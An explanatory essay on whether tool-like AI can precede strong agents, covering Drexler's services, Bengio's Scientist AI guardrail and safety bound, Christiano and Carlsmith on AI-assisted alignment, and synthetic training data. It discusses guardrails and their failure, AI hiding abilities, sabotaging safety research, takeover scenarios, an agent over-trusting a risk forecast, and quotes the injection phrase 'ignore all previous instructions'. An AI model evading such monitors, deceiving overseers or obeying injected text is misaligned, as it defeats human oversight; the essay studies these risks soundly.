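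Ngo's point about coordination is harder to answer. A large project needs something to choose the services, combine their work and change the plan when a step fails. An AI overseer that did this would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to follow a plan for months, which would make it close to a strong agent. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into limited services as well, and their disagreement would then be about how much this would reduce performance. People could oversee the project instead, but Ngo expects companies to remove a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice, and perhaps to give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

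Shah worried that developers might produce a long-term planner in a different way, by applying powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment where only such planners score well. He thought Drexler had not engaged enough with this possibility.

### Building an agent out of services

Critics also asked why somebody would not simply connect the services, which would create a version of Tallinn's master program with better components. One service could make plans, another could carry them out, and the two could order whatever else they needed over the internet.

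Shah's first answer was that each part would still be limited. The planner might think for an hour and stop, and the other service might carry out only the next step, so neither would have a reason to preserve itself. A critic replied that the plan could still include deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan rather than in either service, but he still thought this an improvement, because people can read a plan before anyone carries it out. However, a builder in a hurry could have the plan carried out without anyone reading it.

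Drexler gives little reason to think that connecting the parts would be difficult. He says that building a general agent requires conceptual breakthroughs, while services grow out of ordinary research. But the loops that researchers later built around language models needed no great breakthrough, although the early ones produced weak agents. He also concedes most of the critics' point, writing that comprehensive services would lower the barriers to building general agents and that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Interacting services might even develop agent-like behaviour that no one intended.

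### Which premises Drexler and Barak accept

Drexler accepts premises 1 and 2 of the deferral argument. He goes beyond premise 1, since he expects very capable services to come before strong agents. On premise 2, automated research is central to his account, and he thinks it could make AI advance surprisingly fast.

On premise 3, he accepts that the motives exist but disputes how strong they are. He calls the practical incentive to build self-transforming agents "remarkably small", but expects scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition to attract some people to the project anyway. Barak accepts the premise more readily. He doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits.

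So neither Drexler nor Ngo thinks the world will stay free of agents by default. Drexler predicts that general agents will probably arrive "unless actively prevented". His disagreement with the deferral argument is over premise 4, because he thinks people who already have superintelligent services could use them to prevent or contain dangerous agents. Ngo expects unified agents to overtake the services eventually, because they would be more efficient and would work harder at improving themselves. He advises against relying on global coordination to stop people from building them, because it is hard and "humans are generally bad at it".

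## The case for building a non-agentic system first

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, is trying to build a non-agentic system called *Scientist AI* that could help contain dangerous agents. Drexler also had this use in mind for his services. Bengio wants the system to exist before agents become too capable for anyone to check, and in June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

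Bengio doesn't think the world needs agents. He told TIME in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* that the choice between building agents and giving up AI's benefits is a false one. But his programme doesn't depend on everyone agreeing, since Scientist AI is also meant to check the agents that others build.

### Three uses for a system without goals

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to speed up science, including medicine. They argue that designing good experiments requires estimating probabilities but doesn't require an agent. If two theories of a disease predict different results from the same blood test, running the test would help decide between them, whereas a test on which they agree would not. A system that can estimate how probable each result is under each theory can therefore rank the possible tests, and people can choose which to run.

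Scientist AI is also meant to serve as a guardrail. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and software would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had set.

Finally, they want it to help researchers build even smarter systems, including superintelligent ones. They think using agents for this would be especially dangerous, presumably because an agent could design a successor that shares its goals. This is close to what the deferral argument predicts, since researchers would be using a tool-like system to build its successor. Bengio hopes that careful researchers will do so first and with better advice.

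Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. This makes the timing difficult, because LawZero began with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, far too little to train a model on the scale of the leading companies. It planned to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version. Jaan Tallinn, who had put the deferral argument to Karnofsky in 2011, was one of the first backers. In a later interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio called on companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems, which would also give his own project time to catch up.

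### Labelling text as claims or facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio's team at LawZero, describes a design meant to let a model learn from human text without imitating the goals in it. Before training, software sorts every record into two kinds. A factual record is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time.

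The team's example is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record as true that the Society made this claim in 2025, but would not label the claim itself true or false.

During training, a component called the *Explainer* proposes statements that might explain each record. Whenever a source asserts something, the Explainer must include the possibility that the assertion is true. For example, if a compound is poisonous, that one fact would explain warnings from many chemists writing in different languages, so the warnings make the hypothesis more probable. A user can then ask whether the compound is poisonous instead of asking what a chemist would say.

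Labelling might also weaken a common attack on language models, in which somebody hides the words "ignore all previous instructions" in a document. Scientist AI would treat those words as a record that somebody wrote them. LawZero, in *The Case for Scientist AI*, expects such attacks to be much less effective but says the question needs more study.

The whole design depends on sorting text correctly, but the team lists only requirements for this step and has no finished algorithm. They do say that doubtful records should be treated as communication acts, which is sensible because a false claim placed in the factual category would count as evidence about the world.

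### Predicting what the evidence supports

The central component is a *predictor*, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign after starting from some initial beliefs and taking all the data into account. In symbols, the target for a statement *y* in context *x* is

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

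where *P*₀ stands for the initial beliefs and *D*ₙ for the dataset of *n* labelled records.

Suppose there are only two theories of tomorrow's weather, A and B, and they start out equally probable. If the data are four times as probable under A as under B, the theories' probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. If A gives a 90% chance of rain and B gives 10%, the probability of rain is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Scientist AI would in effect do this with every theory that can be expressed in language, mathematics or computer code, with simpler theories starting out more probable.

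No computer can do that calculation exactly, so LawZero plans to train a neural network, *Q*, to approximate it. The training loss reaches zero only when *Q* matches the posterior. For a hard question, the Explainer can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement and combines the results. People can also inspect these statements as a chain of reasoning.

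Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its starting beliefs, its data and its computing power, and not on the effects those answers might have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, but because its training has a single correct target, they expect more computing power to make it both more accurate and safer. They contrast this with evidence that current models become more prone to deception as developers train them further.

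### Training that never rewards an effect

One worry is that if developers rewarded a predictor whenever its forecasts came true, it could learn to make forecasts that changed events to match them. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who has to predict the result. He can predict a defeat and then play badly enough to cause one.

LawZero proposes *consequence-invariant training*, in which training does not depend on what the predictor's answers would cause. Developers fix the dataset beforehand and adjust the network only to explain it better. This excludes reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes in the world. It also excludes releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best. Developers can still add observations of what happened after a release to the dataset for a new round of training, as ordinary records.

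The predictor can still estimate the effects of its own answers when somebody asks. A published forecast of a share price may move the price, so the software around the predictor looks for a forecast that remains correct after people have heard it. More than one forecast may qualify, since a 90% forecast of a bank run might cause the run, while a 2% forecast might keep depositors calm. The software then has to choose by rules that people have written and can audit, and one acceptable rule is to prefer the safer forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) offers a method for such cases and also proposes giving the guardrail a range of probabilities for harm. The guardrail would judge a release by the top of the range, and could allow it, refuse it or defer the decision.

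The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. If two possible futures are equally probable given everything known so far, swapping them should make no difference to the training. The team illustrates this with a number *z* that moves up or down by one at each step, where the predictor's published forecast affects the odds. Let *b*(*z*) be the amount by which the forecast favours moving up. For a consequence-invariant predictor, the symmetry between up and down requires

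*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

Such a predictor can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point. It would have to push upward at both 2 and −2, but the equation makes the push at −2 the opposite of the push at 2. But it could steer the number to 0, because pushing down at 2 and up at −2 satisfies the equation. The protection therefore covers only goals that break a symmetry, and the real world may have fewer useful symmetries than a number line. The team also admits that consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. Developers would have to build it into the training code.

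### One question through the guardrail

An honest answer can help somebody do harm, so LawZero doesn't intend to release the predictor's answers directly. Ordinary software, called the *scaffold*, first uses the predictor to compare two futures, one in which it releases the answer and one in which it withholds it. People have to define the harmful event *H* in advance. The guardrail then calculates

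Δ = logit *Q*(*H* if released) − logit *Q*(*H* if withheld),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and any negative result counts as zero. If Δ is at least as large as a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer.

In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that a certain series of steps will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. LawZero gives no figures for the threshold or for the risk if the system doesn't answer, so the 1% and 0.1 below are only illustrative.

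1. The predictor draws on what it learned from the labelled data, such as laboratory measurements and records of what chemists have written. It gives the statement a probability of 55%.
2. The scaffold asks how probable the harmful event would be if it released that figure. The predictor answers 30%.
3. The scaffold asks for the same probability if it released nothing. Suppose the answer is 1%.
4. The guardrail calculates Δ = ln(0.3/0.7) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 3.75.
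5. With a threshold of 0.1, this is far too high. The user receives a symbol meaning "no prediction".

Because the rule uses log-odds, it mostly measures relative changes when the risk is small. An answer that raised the chance of a disaster from one in a million to two in a million would have a Δ of about 0.69, and the guardrail would withhold it. An answer that raised the chance from 30% to 31% would have a Δ of only about 0.05 and would pass, although it adds far more risk. Anyone using the rule when the risk is already high would probably also want to limit the absolute increase.

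When the guardrail checks an agent, it assesses the agent's proposed action instead of an answer. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the likely benefits and harms before the patch was installed, alongside independent verification and other controls on the system. But blocking an action is not always safe. A self-driving car can't do nothing when the guardrail rejects its next turn, so the system needs a cautious default, such as pulling over.

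The scaffold also has to enforce the guardrail's decision. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a case in which a different forecasting system only advised the agent. The agent was handling an appeal to restore a video and planned to file a public dispute. When the forecast put the risk at zero, the agent took this as confirmation that it had met all the conditions and went ahead with the plan. An over-optimistic forecast can do more harm than no forecast, because the agent may stop checking for itself.

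### The safety bound

The guardrail is only as reliable as the predictor's estimates of harm. A predictor could defeat it by repeatedly rating dangerous releases as safe, and training might accidentally produce such a predictor before it produces an honest one. The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* puts an upper limit on the probability of this.

The team calls a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. Now imagine all possible predictors sorted into bands by training loss, so that those in each band are about equally far from the honest posterior. The bound depends on two numbers:

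- *R*, the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random.
- *C*, the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band.

At any step of training, the theorem then states that

Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The theorem holds because, within any band, the dangerous share starts at *R* or less and training multiplies it by at most *C*. The share therefore can't exceed *C* × *R* in any band, and neither can the average over the bands. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the limit would be 1, which gives no reassurance.

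The safety case therefore depends on reasons to believe that both numbers are small. For *R*, the team points out that the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

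The team offers this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that generally underestimated psychological harm might misjudge all 10,000 messages, and the share of such predictors could be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The team acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful mistakes lie in directions where networks can vary widely without much change in their loss. The design requires training on many questions about harm, which would make such mistakes increase the loss more.

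The argument that *C* is small depends on consequence-invariant training. This training doesn't reward harmful effects, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors over others with the same loss. It could still favour them by coincidence if they shared a feature that the training procedure responds to. The theorem assumes a limit on *C* rather than deriving one.

The team says nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. Researchers could train many networks and search for dangerous ones at each level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

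Even a perfectly honest predictor would need a guardrail that stays safe over a long series of answers, because small risks can accumulate. If the guardrail blocked only answers that raised the log-odds of harm by more than 0.1, then 50 answers could each raise them by 0.09 and still pass. If those increases added up, they would take a 1% risk to about 48%. The team says developers must check or assume that this doesn't happen, perhaps by limiting the total risk across all the system's answers.

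### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only dangers that come from hidden goals or coordinated errors in the predictor. It doesn't cover people deliberately using an honest predictor to do harm, or ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, if the available evidence doesn't indicate that a chemical is dangerous, an honest predictor has no basis for predicting that it is.

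The team also does not claim to have fully solved *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned even when its answers don't have to reflect that knowledge. The Explainer helps with beliefs that the network can express in words, but other beliefs might stay hidden in its parameters.

The most important exclusion for the deferral argument is agents that use the predictor as a component. The team acknowledges that people can build such agents and leaves their safety to later work. Tallinn's master program would need only a predictor that can compare the results of different actions, which Scientist AI is supposed to do very well. The guardrail could block the dangerous actions, but only if people choose to keep it. An honest answer to a request for a plan might also describe how to build an agent.

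*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises two objections to the guardrail. First, it presents mathematical results that, under certain assumptions, a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. That is a good reason to check proposed actions as well as prompts, as LawZero's design does. Second, if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent, people might as well use the trustworthy system and leave the agent out. Bengio would probably welcome that. But a system that predicts as well as an agent won't necessarily be as good at carrying out long tasks, so some companies will still want agents.

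### Whether it could compete

The 2026 paper answers the objection that a non-agentic system would lose to rivals that can run experiments, look things up and adapt to what they find. It proposes that people or auditable software take these actions while the predictor only makes predictions. New documents would be labelled in the same way as the original data, and the predictor could also learn from records of past searches what a search is likely to find.

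The team warns that training the predictor itself through live interaction, with feedback on the results, would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove. LawZero would therefore be training its most important component without the kind of reinforcement learning that has helped make rival agents so capable.

The team argues that its predictor could in principle predict the next word at least as well as an ordinary pretrained model with the same kind of network, data and computing power, because labelling adds information to the text without removing any. They have not tested this, and the design calls for training the predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model, which makes it more expensive to match existing models.

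However, a company could sell an agent and use Scientist AI as a guardrail to check it. The guardrail would then need to compete only at predicting harm, not win customers away from agents. The objection is stronger against using Scientist AI for research, because a laboratory would have to choose it over an agent that might work faster.

Experiments could settle some of this, but the 2026 paper reports none. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. The team has suggested a cheaper first test, which is to train an existing language model further on labelled data with LawZero's objective and see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

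## The case that gradual steps leave developers prepared

Bengio's plan depends on a new kind of system that nobody has built at full scale. Other writers expect ordinary AI development to provide much of the same help. They think people will probably build strong agents eventually, but only after weaker systems have assisted with safety research, so the builders will know far more than anyone does today. Someone who thinks this can accept the whole deferral argument and still hope that the agents won't be misaligned.

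### A team with a better tool

In Karnofsky and Tallinn's 2011 exchange, this idea began as a criticism of the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence itself, a person working with a computer would surpass unaided people before a computer alone did. He concluded that new tools would make the institute's safety research obsolete before general AI existed, and he compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

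In June he went further, arguing that a team with a capable tool could use it to work on the institute's own questions, "very quickly" match everything the institute had produced, and then go well past it. He found it hard to imagine that an AI acting on its own in every domain would be built before such a team existed. He thought even a specialised "philosopher AI", superhuman at philosophy and useless at everything else, might be enough for this work.

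Tallinn accepted that this could happen but wanted a plausible account of how such a team could form. Most of the narrow AI developers he had talked to were unaware of the safety problem, and those who knew of it had often heard about it, directly or indirectly, from the institute. He also thought that, given a double-digit percentage chance of dying in an AI disaster, starting too early was much better than doing nothing.

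Karnofsky argues persuasively that a well-equipped team could do safety research quickly, but he gives little reason to think it would choose to. The first uses he named for a powerful tool were superweapons and medical advances. Early safety researchers may be the ones who persuade a later team to use its tool for safety research, even if the tool soon improves on all their results.

### Help that comes before the danger

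Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a more careful version in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster. He agrees with much of the list. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that an agreement not to build them would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed. He disagrees largely about the order of events.

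Research involves suggesting ideas, noticing what is wrong with them and proposing changes. Christiano expects AI to make small contributions to all of this well before it can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time it can double that pace, it should also be able to greatly speed up research on alignment. He expects AI systems to do research and development much as people do and to get better at it gradually, with no threshold at which a system suddenly becomes smart enough to improve itself.

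He also doubts that a system could hide its abilities until it was ready to attack. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. Before an AI can design molecular machines, developers will have seen one do something slightly less impressive. Because they keep training their systems as the systems become more intelligent, their safety methods don't have to hold up across a single leap from low intelligence to high.

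Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right the first time failure would be irreversible. He rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier failures, because researchers can already produce small-scale versions of the failures they fear and experiment on them.

Christiano's optimism is limited. He warns that companies can make valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it. AI's share of intellectual work could also grow from a tiny minority to a large majority in a few years, leaving little time to use its help with alignment. And he concedes that if people can't solve the problem, AI systems may not be able to either.

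One reader objected under the post that the systems people practise on may not be the ones that become dangerous. The reader expected strong agents to come from *model-based* reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its world works and uses that knowledge to plan. Once this approach dominated the field, it might produce an uncontrollable AI within a couple of years, or even immediately. Lessons from language models would then be of limited use. So far the evidence favours Christiano, since companies have built their leading agents out of language models. But a familiar design can still improve abruptly. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* predicts that AI will progress steadily until it can do research by itself, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it.

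### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, describes the problem as a race between two feedback loops. In the *capabilities loop*, better AI helps developers make still better AI. In the *safety loop*, safe AI helps people make more capable AI safe, measure its dangers and hold back its development when necessary. A developer loses control if its most capable system exceeds the level of capability that the developer knows how to make safe.

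AI already does some of this safety work, such as flagging harmful outputs and labelling parts of a neural network by what they seem to respond to. Carlsmith expects later systems to run whole research projects. They might also secure the world's software against escaped AI systems, or help rival countries negotiate a slowdown and verify that everyone keeps to it.

The relative speed of the loops matters. Suppose a developer's safety knowledge is two years ahead of its most capable system, and both normally advance at the same rate. If AI then makes capabilities research five times faster but safety research only twice as fast, the lead shrinks by three years' worth of progress every year and is gone in eight months. If safety research also became five times faster, the lead would not shrink. Human checking could cause safety research to lag, because it would limit the speed of that research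 just as the human overseer limits Gwern's trading firm.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to transform safety work but cannot overpower humanity. He observes that AI systems could meet the second condition simply by not being agents, so the sweet spot might well fall in a period of powerful tool-like systems. A developer with limited willingness to slow down might do best to do so then, since each month gained would yield the most research. But Carlsmith admits that AI might pass through the sweet spot too fast for anyone to benefit, or that it might not exist. He also thinks people are right to distrust a developer who promises to race ahead and stop just before AI becomes too dangerous.

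In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked whose systems and whose safety knowledge the model describes. Every developer has its own, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. This is a serious problem for using the model to answer the deferral argument, because premise 3 requires only that *some* developers want strong agents. A careful company could stay within the limits of its safety knowledge for years while a careless rival exceeded its own. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed multiple developers in an earlier essay and had left them out of the model for simplicity.

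### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for expecting people to stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but remained technologies that people used. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

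The prediction rests on a distinction between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Early adopters then use the product to build simple apps, and much later people change their habits around what it can do. Each stage moves at its own pace. According to a summary of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit the speed of adoption. They also consider existing institutions sufficient to maintain human control, according to a course page from Aalborg University.

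If they are right, society will see many limited agents make limited mistakes before it trusts agents with anything vital. But slow adoption offers the least protection inside the companies that build AI. A hospital may take decades to trust an agent, whereas an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. A strong agent can also exist without many customers. The essay therefore gives a better reason to think society won't quickly hand control to agents than to think nobody will build a dangerous one.

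Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in September 2025. They wrote that readers who had moved toward their position because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it, since one product release should not change anybody's view of where AI is heading. The same applies to an impressive release. The rise in METR's time horizons since then is a trend across many models, but time horizons measure what models can do on test tasks, and much of the "normal technology" thesis concerns how quickly people put such abilities to use. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson still treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

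### Plausible research that fails

Christiano and Carlsmith both rely on people being able to recognise good safety research when an AI produces it. Carlsmith lists the possibility that they can't as one of three fundamental objections to his own proposal. The other two are that AI systems might sabotage the research and that any AI capable enough to help would also be capable of taking over. Both are much weaker if the AI is tool-like, but people could still be unable to tell whether its work is good.

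Developers want an AI to work out how to make powerful AI safe because they don't know how to do it themselves. If they train the AI by grading its attempts, they will reward what already seems right to them, and the AI will repeat their mistakes convincingly. Yudkowsky and Wentworth have both made this argument, which *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* summarises as "garbage-in, garbage-out". Grading research is easier than writing it, but perhaps not by much. In 2021, people who had followed the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano over how suddenly AI would advance were still unsure who was right. AI-written research might leave them just as unsure.

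This could all happen even if the AI had no intentions. Training on human approval favours whatever people approve of, including errors that all the graders share. It could therefore produce a safety method that works on every weak system but fails on the first strong agent, when it is too late to try again.

Such worries have led MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, to a drastic conclusion. Carlsmith cites a statement from early 2024 that Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

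Christiano replies that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. Similarly, a researcher might recognise an excellent experiment that they could not have thought of.

This advantage is less certain when a claim covers every possible case. To show that a program is insecure, an attacker needs one input that breaks it. To show that it is secure, its author has to rule out all of them:

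insecure: ∃*x* Breaks(*x*)  secure: ∀*x* ¬Breaks(*x*)

Checking the claim that an agent will never deceive its users means considering situations that testers can't safely create, such as a real opportunity to seize power.

Reviewers have the advantage that they can reject any proposal they don't understand and ask for a clearer one. Whether this is enough depends on how common sound proposals are and how often bad ones fool the reviewers. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 proposals, they would accept 90 sound ones and about 5,000 bad ones, so less than 2% of the accepted proposals would be sound. To raise that share to 90%, they would have to accept only about one in 10,000 bad proposals. So even if reviewing proposals is far easier than inventing them, it could still be too inaccurate.

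### Research that people can check

In a follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that how hard alignment research is to check depends on its type. In some work, success means improving a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much other safety research resembles ordinary experimental science. No single number measures whether an experiment was worthwhile, but its results lead to predictions that other people can test, and scientists have a good record of judging such work. Conceptual research, such as deciding whether an imagined threat is realistic or whether an overall case for safety holds up, is the hardest to check. People can mostly evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and their record in similar fields, such as philosophy and futurism, is much weaker.

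Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on methods that help people evaluate difficult work, such as breaking a judgement into smaller ones or having two AI systems debate it. He doesn't assume these methods will succeed, since a large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the job was divided. But he is aiming for AI that matches the best human researchers, and its work should be easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

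People trust a colleague's research partly because they know the colleague is trying to do it well, and they have less evidence of this kind about an AI. Researchers could gather some by examining an AI's internal workings and studying how it behaves on problems they can check, then estimating how it will behave on problems they can't. An AI that solved famous physics puzzles would prove its ability, but it might still tell its graders what they wanted to hear about safety.

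Companies have commercial reasons to solve the checking problem, since they also want AI to develop medicines, plan business strategies and improve AI itself. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this but worries that the solutions will come too late. Capabilities research has more measurable targets, so developers may be able to automate it first, and the capabilities loop would then pull ahead. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an expert-level AI safety researcher without major conceptual advances that can't be checked. He assumes they will need such advances for superintelligence, so developers would depend most on research they can't test when building the most dangerous systems.

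## Current models as graders, data generators and environment builders

Premise 2 of the deferral argument holds that the first transformative systems will speed up AI research even if they lack strong agency. Today's models already help in a way that doesn't require them to do research. To train an agent by reinforcement learning, developers need thousands of tasks, environments to practise them in and a way to score each attempt. People used to make most of this by hand, but models now produce much of it, in addition to writing code inside AI companies.

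*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) cites the technical reports on five leading Chinese models as evidence that synthetic data is the core of reinforcement learning for agents. It adds that the companies have neither released these datasets nor described in detail how they made them. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from developers' accounts of their own models and from research teams that openly build similar systems.

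### Grading answers

Preference models, which predict what human raters would like, originally learned from people who picked the better of two answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had a language model make the comparisons for harmlessness, while people still made those for helpfulness. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. The model first used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. It then read pairs of answers and estimated how likely each was to fit a principle better. If it gave the first answer a probability of 0.8, the preference model was trained to predict 0.8 for that pair.

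Newer graders often work from a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using fixed rules to score reasoning and agent tasks by their outcome. For more general requests, a model scores each answer against a rubric specific to that request.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, has its model Kimi K2 grade its own answers on tasks such as creative writing. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model compares answers two at a time, using criteria that include general values for the assistant, rules against known tricks for getting a high score, and human-written rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. A model that overrated some habit would keep rewarding itself for it, so Moonshot keeps retraining the grader on tasks whose answers a program can check. It expects the improvement to carry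 over to tasks that a program can't check.

### Writing tasks and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning works poorly on a model that never succeeds, so developers usually train it on demonstrations first. To make these demonstrations for Kimi K2, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and used models to generate over 20,000 more, for fields from financial trading to robot control. Its pipeline then generated thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and tools, along with tasks and rubrics for them.

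To produce a demonstration, one model played the agent and another played a user with a particular way of talking. A simulator returned the result of each tool call and tracked what had changed. It sometimes returned a partial failure, as real software does. A model then compared each transcript with the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones. The pipeline gave Kimi K2 tens of thousands of examples to imitate.

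Filtering lets a model produce demonstrations that are better than its average work. Suppose 30% of its attempts are good, and the grader accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of every 100 attempts, the grader keeps 27 good ones and 7 bad ones, so about 79% of the training examples are good. The same arithmetic looked discouraging for AI-written alignment research mainly because sound proposals might be very rare.

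Training on demonstrations alone can make a model fairly good at agentic tasks. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a task simulator that produced 161,608 examples containing about 1.3 billion tokens. With simulated data and no dedicated reinforcement learning, Solar Open scored 60 on τ²-Bench, a test in which agents use tools to help simulated customers. Kimi K2 scored 66.1 after its full training, although the two developers may have averaged the parts of the test differently.

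DeepSeek uses several agents to write search questions. One agent starts from an obscure subject, explores it with a search engine, and writes a question and an answer. Other agents try to answer the question, and another agent checks all the answers. DeepSeek keeps the question only if the original answer is correct and every other answer is wrong. This selects for questions that the models can write and check but can't yet answer reliably.

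DeepSeek also trains specialist models by reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematics, programming and search, then uses them to write training data for its general model. It reports that models trained on this data perform only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning removes the difference.

Other developers aim the new tasks at a model's weaknesses. *SENTINEL* (2026) generates tasks based on the failures of the model in training, so the tasks change as it learns. The paper also describes earlier methods that first find a sequence of tool calls that works and then write a request it would satisfy, which guarantees that the task has a solution.

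Some developers say they train research agents without human-written examples. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a fully automatic method that supplies data for every stage of training without costly human annotation. *QUEST* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter agent trained on fully synthetic tasks had the best overall results among recent open-weight agents on eight benchmarks. The developers ran that comparison themselves, and the result reflects the whole training recipe, not just the tasks.

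### Building places to practise

An agent can't learn to use software by reading about it. It needs something that responds when it acts, and building this by hand is slow. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, note that two hand-built collections for testing agents contain only three and five environments. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on far more:

| Type of task | Tasks | Environment | Source of the request |
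|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | real | synthetic |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | real | existing text |
| Solving problems with code | 5,908 | real | existing text |
| General agent tasks | 4,417 | synthetic | synthetic |

About 64% of these tasks have a synthetic request, while only 5% also have a synthetic environment. But models contributed more to the environments than the 5% figure suggests. Even the "real" software projects needed setting up, and an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 installed the necessary packages and ran the tests for tens of thousands of them.

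For the general tasks, an agent built 1,827 environments from scratch:

1. Given a category such as travel planning, the agent collects data from the internet and stores it in a database.
2. It writes a set of tools for using the data, such as a function that lists all the hotels in a city.
3. It writes an easy task, a program that solves the task with those tools, and another program that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises the programs.
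4. It makes the task harder in stages, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.

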